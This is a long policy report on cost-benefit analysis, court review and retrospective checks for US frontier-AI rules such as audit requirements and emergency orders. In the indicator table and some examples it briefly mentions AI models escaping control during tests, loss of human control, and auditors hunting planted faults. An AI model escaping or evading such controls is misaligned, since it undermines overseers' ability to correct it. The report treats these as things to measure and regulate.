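| Chance of a disaster | The questions, the range of answers and the reasons for disagreement | One figure from unnamed experts |
| Effect of audits | Reasons for expecting auditors to find faults and developers to fix them | A bare statement that audits remove 10 per cent of the risk |
| Costs | Audit fees and release delays, or a reason why the agency cannot estimate the delays | The fees for a quick review, alongside the benefits of a thorough one |
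| Alternatives | A comparison with reporting duties and with stricter audits | A comparison with no rule only |
| Public comments | An answer to developers' evidence on cost | No answer to a serious objection |

The agency would have to show only that a reasonable official could think the yearly chance of disaster exceeds the break-even point of 0.2 per cent, not prove that it does. Its range of estimates includes many values above that point. Disagreement among experts should not invalidate the rule either, because courts usually let an agency choose between conflicting scientific views if it explains its choice.

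The agency's rule would be harder to defend if the agency's own record contained the $4 billion of delay costs, which put the break-even point far above the agency's whole range. In a 1993 case about water heaters, the D.C. Circuit faulted the Energy Department because it adopted a standard that failed the department's own cost-benefit test and gave no reason to disregard the result. The statute in that case required the test, so an AI agency might have more freedom, but it would still need a good reason to adopt a rule that failed. It might argue that the dollar figures left out a serious harm, such as the loss of human control over important decisions.

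A court may not accept OMB's guidance as a sufficient reason for an important choice. In 1985 the D.C. Circuit rejected an analysis of appliance standards partly because the Energy Department had not explained its 10 per cent discount rate, even though the White House recommended that rate. An AI agency that discounts distant harms at 7 per cent should therefore explain why that rate is appropriate for those harms.

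Secret evidence is a harder problem. In 2007 the same court ruled against limits on truckers' working hours, partly because the agency had not explained to the public how an important crash-risk model worked. An AI agency might base its estimates on classified tests or developers' trade secrets. A judge can read such material in private, but the public can't comment on it. The agency's safest course is probably to publish a summary of the secret evidence and show that the rule would make sense without that evidence.

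Judges may be more lenient with a first rule than with later ones. In 1990 the D.C. Circuit let the government set fuel economy standards without analysing whether smaller cars would be less safe, but by 1992 it demanded that analysis. Once several years of audit reports exist, judges could be less lenient with an agency that still relies only on expert guesses.

### Lawsuits over emergency orders

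Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional emergency order against a developer until the Secretary of Commerce had issued a final one, unless the developer claimed that the law or the Secretary's authority was unconstitutional.

If the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, the developer has until 11 March to request a hearing, which the Secretary may assign to a department officer. The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order and let the developer see the information behind it. If the developer requests the hearing on the last day, the Secretary can decide as late as 10 April. The provisional order ends by 15 April, or earlier if a final order replaces it. The developer could therefore wait about six weeks for ordinary court review. In the earlier example, an order of that length cost one large company $5.8 billion in sales. If the Secretary lets the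 provisional order expire without a final one, the text seems to rule out ordinary review.

Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could hear a challenge to a final order. It would have to set a schedule within ten days and move as fast as possible. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge would apply the arbitrary-and-capricious standard to the Secretary's written reasons, and either side could appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

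Those reasons must explain the facts behind the finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but the bill doesn't require the Secretary to estimate what customers would lose. A developer could argue that the Secretary ignored an important aspect of the problem by shutting down a model when blocking one dangerous use would have been enough. That argument is reasonable because the bill allows such narrow orders, but many judges would hesitate to overrule an official who has warned of an imminent catastrophe.

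In one respect, the bill would give developers more protection in court than they have now. If officials restricted a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk but did not follow the emergency procedure, the restriction would be unenforceable and the developer could sue at once. This protection would probably cover an export letter like the one Anthropic received in June, if officials based it on such a risk.

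### Does judicial scrutiny improve rules?

Masur and Posner, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role*, defend *Business Roundtable* and a 1991 decision that struck down the EPA's ban on most asbestos products. They accept that nearly every scholar who has written about the two cases condemns the decisions, but they think the agencies' analyses had serious defects and the courts were right to object. In the asbestos case, for instance, the EPA had not examined any option between a ban and no further regulation, nor had it examined the dangers of the materials that would replace asbestos.

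Other evidence suggests that agencies respond to the threat of a lawsuit. Bull and Ellig looked at 130 major rules and found that agencies analysed factors more thoroughly when a statute required them to consider those factors. Agencies that had been in court over similar rules also analysed costs and benefits more thoroughly. In another paper, Bull and Ellig propose adding the main elements of an impact analysis to the Administrative Procedure Act, along with a duty to use the best available evidence.

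Critics reply that courts favour costs that are easy to count. In *The Trump Administration Seeks to Paralyze Agencies*, a report for the advocacy group Better Markets, Hall (2025) argues that the financial industry has spent decades demanding numbers that are impossible to produce, to slow, weaken and block rules. Companies can usually document their compliance costs, but the benefit of a rule may be a crisis that did not happen, which a regulator can't document.

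Scrutiny can also delay protection for years. A court approved the limits on truckers' hours only after more than ten years and several lawsuits. After the 1991 asbestos decision, the EPA did not complete another ban on asbestos still in use until 2024. Agencies may also respond by hiding their reasoning. *Regulatory Impact Analysis and Litigation Risk* (Carrigan, Ellig and Xie, 2025) describes a common belief among officials that good analysis helps a rule survive, but notes that drawing attention to the analysis may have drawbacks.

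The critics are right about delay, but the claim that courts always favour weaker regulation seems too strong. The *State Farm* decision went against the Reagan administration, which had repealed a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts without properly considering a rule that required airbags alone. A president who repealed an AI audit rule to save $200 million a year would have to defend the repeal under the same standard.

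Delaying a rule does harm if the rule's benefits exceed its costs. If the yearly chance of the $1 trillion disaster is 0.5 per cent, the audit rule has net benefits of $300 million a year, and three years of litigation that kept it out of force would cost society $900 million. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the rule has net costs of $100 million a year and the same delay would save $300 million, but a judge usually can't tell which figure is right.

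Judges can reduce the harm by sending a rule back for better reasons while leaving it in force, as happened with the mercury limits. This would suit an audit rule whose main fault is a missing explanation. It would be less suitable for a rule that delays every new model, because developers and their customers would continue to face delays under a rule that the agency might never justify.

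## Checking a rule after it takes effect

A judge who reviews a new audit rule has to rely on forecasts, because nobody has yet seen it work. A few years later, a retrospective review can replace some of those forecasts with evidence. Researchers have also used such reviews to check how accurate agencies' forecasts usually are.

### How accurate past forecasts were

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), the best-known comparison of predicted and actual costs, covers 28 rules, mostly on pollution and workplace safety. Agencies had overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated that of only three.

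Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) explain the method in an earlier version with 25 rules. They searched the literature, consulted more than 50 experts, and kept rules that had both an agency forecast and a fairly detailed later study. They counted a forecast as accurate if the later figure fell within the agency's own error range or within 25 per cent of its estimate.

Much of the overestimation of costs occurred because rules reduced pollution less than agencies expected. For example, if an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each on filters but only half of them comply, the total cost and the reduction in pollution are both half the forecast. For rules from the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the forecast cost per unit of pollution removed was too low about as often as it was too high. Companies also found cheaper methods than agencies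 expected, especially under rules with economic incentives, such as tradable pollution permits.

The Office of Management and Budget (2005) also checked benefits. It collected 47 federal rules from 1975 to 1996 for which academics or government agencies had published later evidence, and applied the same 25 per cent standard. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) summarised nine new case studies with 34 comparisons.

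| Study | Sample | Cost forecasts | Benefit forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues | 28 rules | 14 too high, 3 too low | In the 25-rule version: 9 too high, 4 too low, 10 accurate |
| Office of Management and Budget | 47 rules | 16 too high, 12 too low, 12 accurate | 19 too high, 2 too low, 18 accurate |
| Morgenstern | 34 comparisons | 10 too high, 2 too low | 10 too high, 6 too low, 6 accurate |

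The remaining forecasts in the first two rows were either accurate or impossible to check. Many of the benefit figures are in physical units, such as tons of pollution, rather than dollars.

These results suggest that agencies are too optimistic about the benefits of their rules, but don't support the suspicion that they usually hide the costs. In the 2005 study, 12 of the 18 accurate benefit forecasts were for pesticide bans, where the forecast was accurate almost by definition because a ban stops the pesticide's use. Agencies overestimated the ratio of benefits to costs for 22 rules and underestimated it for 14.

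However, these rules are not a random sample. OMB called its 47 rules a "convenience sample" and could not say whether they were typical. The original plan for Morgenstern's project was to avoid this problem by studying whole classes of rules, but it was dropped because of missing data. Checks that cover both costs and benefits are even rarer. *Regulatory Policy*, a review of the same literature, found only five rules with both later cost estimates and reasonably good later measures of benefits, all from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration.

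Three rules in the 2005 study dealt with rare industrial disasters, which makes them the closest comparison for frontier AI. OSHA overestimated the benefits of its 1991 rule on preventing chemical accidents by a factor of ten. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission slightly underestimated the benefits of a 1988 rule on power failures at nuclear plants, and it forecast about twice the actual cost of a rule on failed reactor shutdowns. Three rules are too few to show a pattern, but an agency that claims audits will remove 10 per cent of the risk from AI could make an error as large as OSHA's.

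Agencies also have trouble predicting how companies will comply. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules. For nearly 70 per cent of the rules, the way companies complied differed substantially from what the agency had expected. An AI agency would probably do no better, since AI developers change their methods faster than power plant operators do.

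### How many rules have no dollar figures

Checking a rule after it takes effect requires a forecast to compare with the results, and many major rules have no forecast in dollars. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on the Benefits and Costs of Federal Regulations* (2025) covers 58 major rules from executive agencies in fiscal year 2023. It counts a rule as major if it meets any of three legal tests, which mostly concern economic effects above $100 million or $200 million a year. Agencies monetised both costs and benefits for 19 rules, only costs for ten and only benefits for one. They monetised neither for the other 28, or 48 per cent.

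This share makes the analyses look worse than they are, because many major rules mainly move federal money, such as Medicare payments, and OMB reports those sums separately. The 2005 OMB study left such rules out. It found that, of about 400 major rules since 1980 that imposed costs on companies or on state and local governments, only about half had a dollar figure for costs or benefits.

The Regulatory Review's figure of 36.7 per cent for fiscal year 2023 matches the 11 of 30 rules with a dollar figure for only costs or only benefits, not the share of rules with no figures.

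### Whether the analysis changes decisions

Better forecasts improve policy only if they lead officials to choose differently, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do. In 2005, OMB argued that agencies might often have made the same choice even if they had known the true figures, but it left the question to future studies. Its example was the airbag requirement. The government had overstated by a factor of three or more how many lives airbags would save, yet a corrected analysis still found them a relatively good investment.

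One analysis does seem to have affected a decision. Harrington and colleagues describe an early official study of CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as the most influential in the American decision to sign the treaty limiting them. The study generally overestimated the costs, and the United States signed anyway. One treaty isn't enough to show that analysis usually changes decisions. GAO's finding that OIRA significantly affected 25 of 85 rules doesn't show this either, because the reviewers may have had reasons other than the analysis for the changes.

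An error matters most when a rule's estimated benefit is close to its cost. If a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.5 per cent chance each year, the $200 million audit rule prevents $500 million of expected harm. If officials overstated that benefit twofold, the true figure is $250 million and they were still right to adopt the rule. If the chance is 0.3 per cent, the estimated benefit is $300 million, and the same error would put the true benefit at $150 million, less than the rule's cost.

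### How a retrospective review works

Fraas and colleagues advise agencies to plan the review when they adopt the rule, because it is difficult to do a good study later without such a plan. The plan should name the outcomes, the data and the method. Choosing the outcomes in advance also makes it harder for officials to pick whichever result looks best.

The hardest step is to estimate what would have happened without the rule. Suppose hired attackers steal model weights in 40 of 100 simulated attacks before a security rule, and in 20 of 100 a year after it takes effect. At similar companies that the rule doesn't cover, the number falls from 40 to 30. The rule's estimated effect is 10 fewer thefts per 100 attacks, because the other half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

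Researchers also used a comparison group to check an EPA rule on paper mills, as Morgenstern describes. Compared with mills outside the rule, covered mills cut chloroform emissions by almost exactly as much as the EPA had predicted. The EPA had also predicted a fall in fine particles, but the researchers found no significant fall. Without a comparison group, analysts can use a model of the industry or the price of tradable permits, or fall back on the agency's original baseline.

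The agency then keeps, changes or repeals the rule. Repeal does not recover money already spent. Suppose companies spent $300 million on secure facilities in the first year and spend $50 million a year to run them. Repeal after two years would save the $50 million a year but not the $300 million. A rule that should not have been issued may therefore be worth keeping if its benefits exceed $50 million a year.

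Agencies rarely do a good job of checking rules after they take effect. Every president since Carter has told them to reassess old rules, but according to Fraas and colleagues, the reviews seldom include a new cost-benefit analysis. President Trump's first-term two-for-one order did not explicitly require any study of actual effects, so agencies chose rules to cut and then estimated the savings. Harrington and colleagues point out that studying a rule's effects uses an agency's resources and may embarrass it. A 2019 Senate bill, the SMART Act, would have required agencies to publish, with each significant rule, a plan for measuring its actual costs and benefits.

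### Why this is harder for frontier AI

The FRONTIER Act's strictest duties would cover perhaps five companies, so a comparison of incidents before and after a rule would be noisy. If those companies had ten serious incidents in the year before the rule and six in the year after, the rule might seem to work. But even if the underlying rate had not changed, a split at least this favourable would occur by chance about 23 per cent of the time.

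There may also be no good comparison group. A federal rule would cover all the largest American developers at once, and smaller ones differ from them in many ways. Foreign developers compete for the same customers, so a rule that delays American models could change how quickly foreign companies release theirs. Morgenstern warns that comparisons can fail for this reason when firms share a market. There are too few companies to randomise between them, but an agency could create a better comparison by choosing at random which models or facilities within each company get the more thorough audits first.

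Models also change too quickly for a simple before-and-after comparison. If incidents double in the year after a rule takes effect, the rule may have failed, or developers may have released agents that can do far more damage. Running the same tests on old and new models would help, though developers may train new models on the tests once they are public.

The harm that matters most is also too rare to count. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe is 1 per cent, and officials think there is an even chance that a rule halves it, and otherwise it does nothing. A year without a catastrophe has a 99.5 per cent chance if the rule works and a 99 per cent chance if it doesn't. After one such year, the officials' confidence in the rule should rise from 50 per cent to only 50.1 per cent:

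0.995 ÷ (0.995 + 0.99) = 0.501

Confidence that the rule works should be 51.3 per cent after ten quiet years and 62 per cent after a hundred. One quiet year is almost no evidence that the rule succeeded, as an agency might claim, or that it was unnecessary, as an opponent might. A catastrophe would be stronger evidence, but it would lower confidence only to 33 per cent, because a rule that works would still leave a 0.5 per cent risk.

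### When to look again

Legislators can schedule a review of a rule or make the review depend on events. They can also let the rule expire, or write a formula that updates part of it.

| Method | Example outside AI | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed review date | The Regulatory Flexibility Act requires a review within ten years for rules with a large effect on many small businesses | The EU's AI Act requires a full evaluation by August 2029 and every four years afterwards |
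| Expiry clause | A 2021 health department rule would have set expiry dates for the department's regulations | Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would end after 45 or 90 days unless renewed |
| Automatic threshold | The cost threshold in the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act rises with inflation | None in the AI laws discussed here |
| Review after an event | Under the 2004 space-travel law, a serious accident allowed regulators to set passenger safety rules early | Under the EU's AI Act, a scientific panel can alert officials to a dangerous model |

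Fixed review dates are predictable, but ten years is far too long to wait to review a rule on frontier models. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. Annual reviews suit definitions better than estimates of a rule's effects, which may need more than a year of data. A required review can also be superficial. For example, OMB notes that the Regulatory Flexibility Act does not require agencies to check their original estimates of costs and benefits.

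A threshold can be updated automatically only if it is tied to a reliable index. Inflation works well for thresholds in dollars, and OMB puts the mandates act's original $100 million threshold at about $200 million today. No comparable index shows how much training compute makes a model dangerous. Suppose a law covered any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest one. If the largest training run grew from 10^27 to 4 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise from 10^26 to 4 × 10^26. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, although it was no safer than before. The formula would limit the number of companies covered, but an agency would need capability tests to decide whether the models it excluded could safely be left out.

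Tying a review to an event means officials have something new to examine. Waiting for a catastrophe would defeat the purpose, so the triggers for frontier AI should be smaller incidents or test results, such as a model completing a simulated attack on a power grid for the first time. These triggers need careful definition, because the Hugging Face attack would arguably have prompted a review under the FRONTIER Act's definition of a critical incident, but not under California's. If developers report the events themselves, they also have a reason to classify them as minor.

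Agencies could also use reviews to adjust rules based on their costs. The Center for Progressive Reform's *(Mis)Estimating Regulatory Costs* notes that laws often provide relief when compliance costs are unexpectedly high, and suggests adding an automatic ratchet to tighten rules when costs are low. An AI agency might, for instance, require less thorough audits if audits delayed releases by more than a month, and more thorough ones if audits turned out to be cheap.

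### The dispute over expiry clauses

Supporters of expiry clauses argue that agencies ignore requests to review old rules because ignoring them has no consequences. If a rule will lapse on a known date, the agency has to produce evidence for keeping it or lose the rule. The history of presidential requests since Carter supports this argument. The argument seems especially strong for frontier AI, where a required test may be useless after two generations of models.

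According to OMB, the health department's rule imposing such a clause would also have had extensive effects on state and local governments. The department withdrew the rule in 2022. In April 2025, President Trump ordered energy and environmental agencies to put expiry dates on many of their rules, with extensions possible after public comment (Executive Order 14270).

One objection to sunset clauses is that every renewal gives companies another chance to lobby, and they have the advantage because the rule expires if officials do nothing. Five large developers can easily afford this lobbying, while a new agency may have to assign its best staff to defending old rules. If renewal requires a vote in Congress, the rule could also lapse because of an unrelated political dispute.

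Expiry dates can also discourage lasting investments in safety. Suppose a developer can comply with a security rule by building a secure facility for $120 million or by paying contractors $15 million a year. If the rule lasts ten years, the facility is cheaper ($120 million versus $150 million). If the rule expires after three years and has an even chance of being renewed for another seven, the contractors cost $97.5 million on average, so the developer hires them. The facility might have protected the model weights better, and it would have kept some of its value even if the rule lapsed.

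The case for automatic expiry is stronger for some duties than for others. A list of required tests becomes outdated quickly and requires little long-term investment, so an expiry date does little harm. Security standards and incident reporting need stability, and a lapse in reporting would leave a gap in the record that a review depends on. A review on a fixed date, with a published decision, seems better for these duties than automatic expiry.

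### What to measure from the first day

A frontier AI rule could start collecting the following indicators as soon as it takes effect.

| Indicator | What it helps to measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes and other control failures per 1,000 test runs, by severity | Whether models are getting harder to control | Developers can choose easier tests |
| Share of deliberately planted faults that auditors find | Auditors' skill | Real faults may be harder to find |
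| Serious faults found in audits, whether the developer already knew, and days until repair | What audits add | Developers may claim they already knew |
| Success rate of simulated thefts of model weights | Security | Results depend on the attackers' skill |
| Hours from an incident to its discovery and to the report | Speed of warning | Undiscovered incidents are missing |
| Audit fees, staff hours and computing used for required work | Direct costs | Companies may include work they would do anyway |
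| Date a model was ready, date of release and reasons for the gap | Delay | "Ready" is open to interpretation |
| Training runs that end just below the legal threshold | Avoidance of the rule | Companies below the threshold may not have to report |

The agency should also ask for the previous year's figures at the start, so that it has something to compare the first year with. Some results would have to stay confidential, but the agency could publish totals across companies.

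With this data, the agency could update its estimate of an audit's effect without waiting for a disaster. Take the earlier example in which audits remove a fifth of the risk (auditors find 50 per cent of dangerous faults, and developers fix 80 per cent of those and would have missed 50 per cent on their own). Suppose that in the first year auditors find 8 of 20 planted faults. They also report 40 serious real faults, of which the developers fix 36 and had already found 28. The new estimate is 10.8 per cent:

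0.4 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.108

For the $200 million audit rule and a $1 trillion disaster, the break-even probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.19 per cent a year. If the agency still thinks the true probability is between 0.1 and 1 per cent, the rule no longer passes at the low end of that range. The biggest shortfall is that developers already knew about 70 per cent of the faults, so the agency might tell auditors to spend less time repeating the developers' own tests and more time on areas those tests don't cover.

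## Design features that would matter

A president could make most of the six changes below by executive order, but the next president could cancel them just as easily. Congress could make them last by adding them to a law such as the FRONTIER Act. No government seems to combine all six today, so the evidence for them comes from related procedures. Figures in the worked examples are invented unless a source is named.

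### Coverage by effect

The June 2026 letter to Anthropic and the request to OpenAI probably needed no analysis because neither was a general rule. Under an effects test, officials would have to analyse any federal action, whatever its form, that was likely to cost the economy $100 million a year or to hold back a frontier model for more than a week. The test would cover export letters, emergency orders, informal requests and the company-by-company waivers that Goodwin criticises.

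The National Environmental Policy Act has worked roughly this way since 1970. It requires a study of any major federal action, including a permit for one company, that significantly affects the environment. Critics blame these studies for years of delay, and officials would raise the same objection here. The risk of delay seems smaller for frontier AI, because only a few federal actions in 2026 would have met the test and officials could analyse urgent ones afterwards.

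Informal requests are the hardest to cover, since an official who telephones a company may leave no written record. Congress could require developers to disclose any such request in the transparency report for each release. De Mooy would also limit the possible outcomes of a government review of a model. Officials could let the release proceed, attach conditions, allow a limited deployment, delay the release for a fixed period, or restrict the model under a named legal authority. Some companies might cooperate less if they expected the requests to become public, but officials probably shouldn't be able to determine who can use a major product through a request they won't put in writing.

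### Secret evidence and an outside reader

An agency can publish its analysis even when some of the evidence is classified. It would put test results and intelligence in a secret annex and publish the ranges it drew from them. An outside reader with a security clearance would compare the two and sign a public statement. For example, the reader might confirm that the annex supports the lower figure for yearly disaster risk, 0.1 per cent, but report that the upper figure, 1 per cent, depends on a single test of one model.

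This seems to have no precedent in rulemaking, but governments do something similar elsewhere. The American court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance can appoint outside lawyers with clearances to advise it, and Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation reads secret material and publishes reports.

One or two readers would cost little, but an agency that chose its own readers might pick people who rarely disagreed with it. Congress could instead give the choice to the head of GAO, which already audits classified programmes. Intelligence agencies would object that every extra reader could leak, and that a rival government might learn something even from a vague public range. Recent practice has moved towards more secrecy. De Mooy writes that, days after the president signed the June order on frontier models, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards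 and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing office, to stop publishing its assessments.

### One page of assumptions

Impact analyses are often too long and technical for the people they affect, according to a 2023 article from the Cato Institute. It recommends that each analysis begin with a summary of the costs and benefits of the chosen policy and its realistic alternatives. For frontier AI, the agency should also list the few assumptions that could change its decision. The page for the $200 million audit rule might look like this, if the agency's best estimate is that a $1 trillion disaster has a 0.4 per cent chance of happening each year:

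| Assumption | Best estimate | Range | The rule stops being worthwhile if the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the disaster | 0.4% | 0.1–1% | Below 0.2% |
| Share of the risk that audits remove | 10% | 2–20% | Below 5% |
| Yearly cost of audits | $200 million | $100–500 million | Above $400 million |
| Extra delay to one large developer's releases, per year | None | 0–30 days | Above 1.5 days |

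The last row uses the earlier high estimate of $4 billion for a 30-day delay, or about $133 million a day. It shows that a developer who doubts the rule should collect evidence about delay before arguing about audit fees.

Each limit assumes that the other figures are at their best estimates, so the page can mislead when several are wrong at once. If the yearly chance is 0.3 per cent and audits remove 6 per cent of the risk, both figures are within their limits, but the rule prevents only $180 million of harm and fails. The agency should include at least one row that combines pessimistic assumptions.

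The White House has already used one-page explanations for a different purpose. In *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (2025), President Trump told agencies to write one for each rule they had flagged as possibly unlawful but decided not to repeal. The page would take a few days of staff time. Agency lawyers might object that it would give opponents a list of weak points to attack in court. That is a real drawback, but a competent opponent would find most of those points anyway, and without the page the public would miss most of them.

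### Technical review by people who can test models

OIRA lacks the expertise to judge tests of AI models. A similar problem came up when the White House wanted it to review tax rules. Brookings' *How OIRA and Treasury Can Work Together to Improve Tax Regulation* warned that the office had few tax experts and that its usual methods did not suit tax rules.

A separate technical body could check a rule's factual claims while OIRA reviewed the economics. For a rule requiring audits, the technical body might plant faults in an older model, have auditors look for them, and publish the share they found. OIRA and the agency would have to use that figure or explain why they preferred another.

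The technical body should not decide whether the rule is worth its cost. Graham and Noe (2026) argue in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review?* that OIRA has a broader view because it reviews rules from many agencies, while an agency devoted to one mission can develop "tunnel vision". A group of AI testers might likewise favour every test that finds something, however long the test delays a release.

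CAISI is an obvious candidate to do the review, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which would write the FRONTIER Act's rules, and an administration that can stop CAISI's reports could also suppress an inconvenient review. Congress could put the reviewers outside Commerce and require them to publish. At AVERI's cost per employee, fifteen staff would cost about $7 million a year. Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle than funding, because many qualified people work for the companies the rule would cover. Developers would also object to giving another organisation access to their models.

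### A log, firm deadlines and a short form for emergencies

OIRA's current disclosure duties do not cover most contacts with the rest of the White House. A fuller log would list every outside contact with any White House office about a rule, as well as every substantive change and the office that asked for it. OIRA could publish the contacts within five working days. The agency could publish the changes with the proposed rule, while the public can still comment on them.

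The log would need to record only each change and who requested it, not the emails in which officials argued about it. This partly addresses OMB's likely worry that officials would put less in writing. Some would still move the discussion to the telephone, which no log can fully prevent.

OIRA's review should have a minimum length as well as a maximum. Arnold & Porter's *New OMB Memorandum Signals Push to Accelerate Deregulatory Actions* (2025) describes an EPA proposal on PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals, for which OIRA unexpectedly finished its review in much less than 90 days. When a review ends early, outsiders who wait to request a meeting can miss their chance. A review of 15 to 45 days would give them some time to ask without letting OIRA hold a rule indefinitely. As now, the agency could publish the rule if OIRA missed the deadline.

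Reviews of models need clear limits too. De Mooy notes that in the GPT-5.6 case nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify an extension, or what would happen when it ended. She proposes that an agency notify an inspector general or Congress if it misses a reporting deadline.

In an emergency, officials could act first and, within five working days, publish a two-page notice giving the reason for the restriction, its estimated cost per day, the narrower measures they rejected and an end date. If the restriction lasted 30 days, they would have to publish a fuller analysis. Under this schedule, officials would have had to explain the 19-day Anthropic restriction after about a week, early enough for customers to point out a cheaper alternative.

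### The same analysis for weaker rules

In October 2025 OIRA's acting administrator told agencies to presume that deregulatory actions do not trigger certain "substantive analytic requirements", according to Eno Center for Transportation's *Implementing the Deregulatory Agenda*. DLA Piper (2025) reports that he also encouraged agencies to ask OIRA when such an action needs a cost-benefit analysis. He justified this by saying that the "ossification" of rulemaking slows agencies and burdens the administration's agenda (quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Speeding Up the Deregulatory Process*, 2025).

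Slow rulemaking delays useful new rules. Shapiro (2025) points out in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the memo lets agencies claim benefits of deregulation such as "increases in the scope of private freedom" without quantifying them. An agency could then repeal an audit rule to give developers more freedom, without quantifying the added risk.

Running totals have a similar bias. American Action Forum's *Week in Regulation* (2026) counts $1.1 trillion in savings from 57 deregulatory rules in 2026 and $45.7 billion in costs from ten regulatory ones. Neither figure includes the harm that the repealed rules would have prevented or the new ones will prevent.

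Under the sixth change, an agency would fill in the same page of assumptions when it repealed, weakened or postponed a rule. It could not put the yearly chance of disaster at 0.4 per cent when adopting the audit rule and 0.05 per cent when repealing it without explaining what new evidence had changed its estimate.

Courts have already enforced part of this principle. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* (Lienke 2023) describes a 2016 Education Department rule that made it easier for students misled by their colleges to have their loans cancelled. The department postponed the rule in 2017, arguing that this would help the government avoid $16.6 billion in costs. It also claimed that borrowers would lose nothing, although most of the savings would come from not cancelling their debts. Fourteen months later a judge struck down the delay, partly because the department had ignored the harm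 to borrowers.

An agency should have to analyse a rule it does not adopt only when it withdraws a published proposal, rejects a formal petition or declines to use a power that Congress told it to consider using. It could not analyse every such rule, because there is no limit to the rules it could have written.

Equal treatment would slow some worthwhile repeals. If the true yearly chance of disaster is 0.1 per cent, the audit rule loses $100 million a year, and a three-month delay to analyse its repeal would cost $25 million. The administration would presumably object to this cost. Shapiro thinks that, after the October memo, a president who favours regulation also has little reason to require detailed analysis, and concludes that the analysis can survive only outside the executive branch. Congress could create an office for this, similar to the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates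 what bills will cost. The office would need a legal right to see developers' confidential data, or its estimates would be even weaker than the agency's.

### The case for requiring less

Even good analysis is costly if it delays a useful rule. Six more months of study would delay the audit rule, as a lawsuit would, and cost society $150 million if the rule's net benefits are $300 million a year. The study might still be worthwhile if it prevented a serious mistake. Studying a reporting duty that costs $1 million a year for that long would almost certainly not be worthwhile.

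Legal risk is the main argument against a thin analysis. Graham and Noe think recent court decisions make cost-benefit analysis nearly compulsory. In 2026 a federal court in Texas struck down a Federal Trade Commission rule on the information companies must file before a merger. The rule tripled the cost of filing, and the court found that the commission had not adequately shown that the benefits bore a reasonable relationship to the costs, or considered less burdensome alternatives. A court could strike down a reporting rule for frontier developers for the same reasons.

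In 2023, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi interpreted "necessary and appropriate" in a fisheries law to mean that a rule's benefits must reasonably outweigh its costs. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same phrase for yearly updates to its rule on safety frameworks. Graham and Noe acknowledge that they may be biased because they worked at OIRA under George W. Bush, but the court decisions they cite are real. The agency would need to answer the questions those courts asked, though not necessarily at length.

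### The Hamilton Project's proposal

The most developed recent proposal for less analysis is Leiserson's plan in *Reforming regulation*, published in October 2026 by the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group at the Brookings Institution. The plan would stop requiring cost-benefit analysis for "transfer rules", which are rules on taxes and on programmes such as Social Security that mainly move money from one group to another.

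Standard cost-benefit analysis counts a transfer as having no net benefit because one person's gain is another's loss. For a rule meant to produce a transfer, this leaves out the rule's purpose and counts only the paperwork. Leiserson cites 2024 Treasury measures against tax avoidance by large partnerships, which the department expected to raise more than $100 billion over ten years. When the Trump administration moved to reverse part of the plan, it identified only one economic effect in its analysis, a $163 million saving in compliance costs for businesses.

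He would restore an old exemption for tax rules and create new ones for Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid, the health insurance marketplaces and food assistance. Agencies could also exempt other transfer rules one at a time. They would still publish an analysis but choose the method themselves. OIRA could coordinate comments from other departments but could no longer block a rule. The change would not need a new law.

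Experience with tax rules supports him. *Applying the Regulatory Report Card to Tax Regulations* (2025) notes that the Treasury rarely wrote these analyses before 2018. Equitable Growth's *Cost-benefit analysis of U.S. tax regulations has failed. What should come next?* (2020) concluded after two years that the new analyses provided little useful information and often failed to identify giveaways in the rules.

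Lienke agrees that the usual method suits transfer rules badly but opposes a full exemption. Courts have applied the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Michigan v. EPA* to some of these rules, so an agency without common guidance could be more likely to lose in court. An exemption would also leave the public without an explanation of who gains and who pays. He prefers special guidance that lets agencies make a qualitative case that a transfer is fair. *Putting the Public Benefit in Cost Benefit Analysis of Tax Regulations* describes a different proposal, by Hemel, Nou and Weisbach, to count tax revenue as a benefit when it results from a change in behaviour.

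The two sides disagree less than they appear to. In *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, Speck (2026) quotes Leiserson and his colleague Kathleen Bryant as accepting that economic analysis is useful when it informs decisions and helps rules survive in court.

Leiserson's main argument does not extend to most frontier AI rules. An audit rule is supposed to prevent harm, and cost-benefit analysis counts prevented harm as a benefit. The totals often omit that benefit because nobody has estimated it, but the agency can publish a range or a break-even figure. In contrast, cost-benefit analysis usually excludes transfers from the totals however well an agency measures them.

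The argument has some force for rules about power and access. If officials choose which companies may use a new model first, much of the effect is to shift sales from some firms to others. A standard analysis would mostly cancel out these gains and losses, even if the rule's whole purpose was to prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. Lienke's approach seems right for such a rule because the agency would explain who gains and why that is fair, while still counting delays and compliance costs.

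Leiserson's complaint about wasted time is weaker for frontier AI, since the FRONTIER Act calls for only three initial rules. But his plan could help AI review indirectly by exempting transfer rules, which made up roughly half of the rules subject to OIRA review from 2002 to 2023. That would leave OIRA's small staff more time for other rules.

### Lighter substitutes

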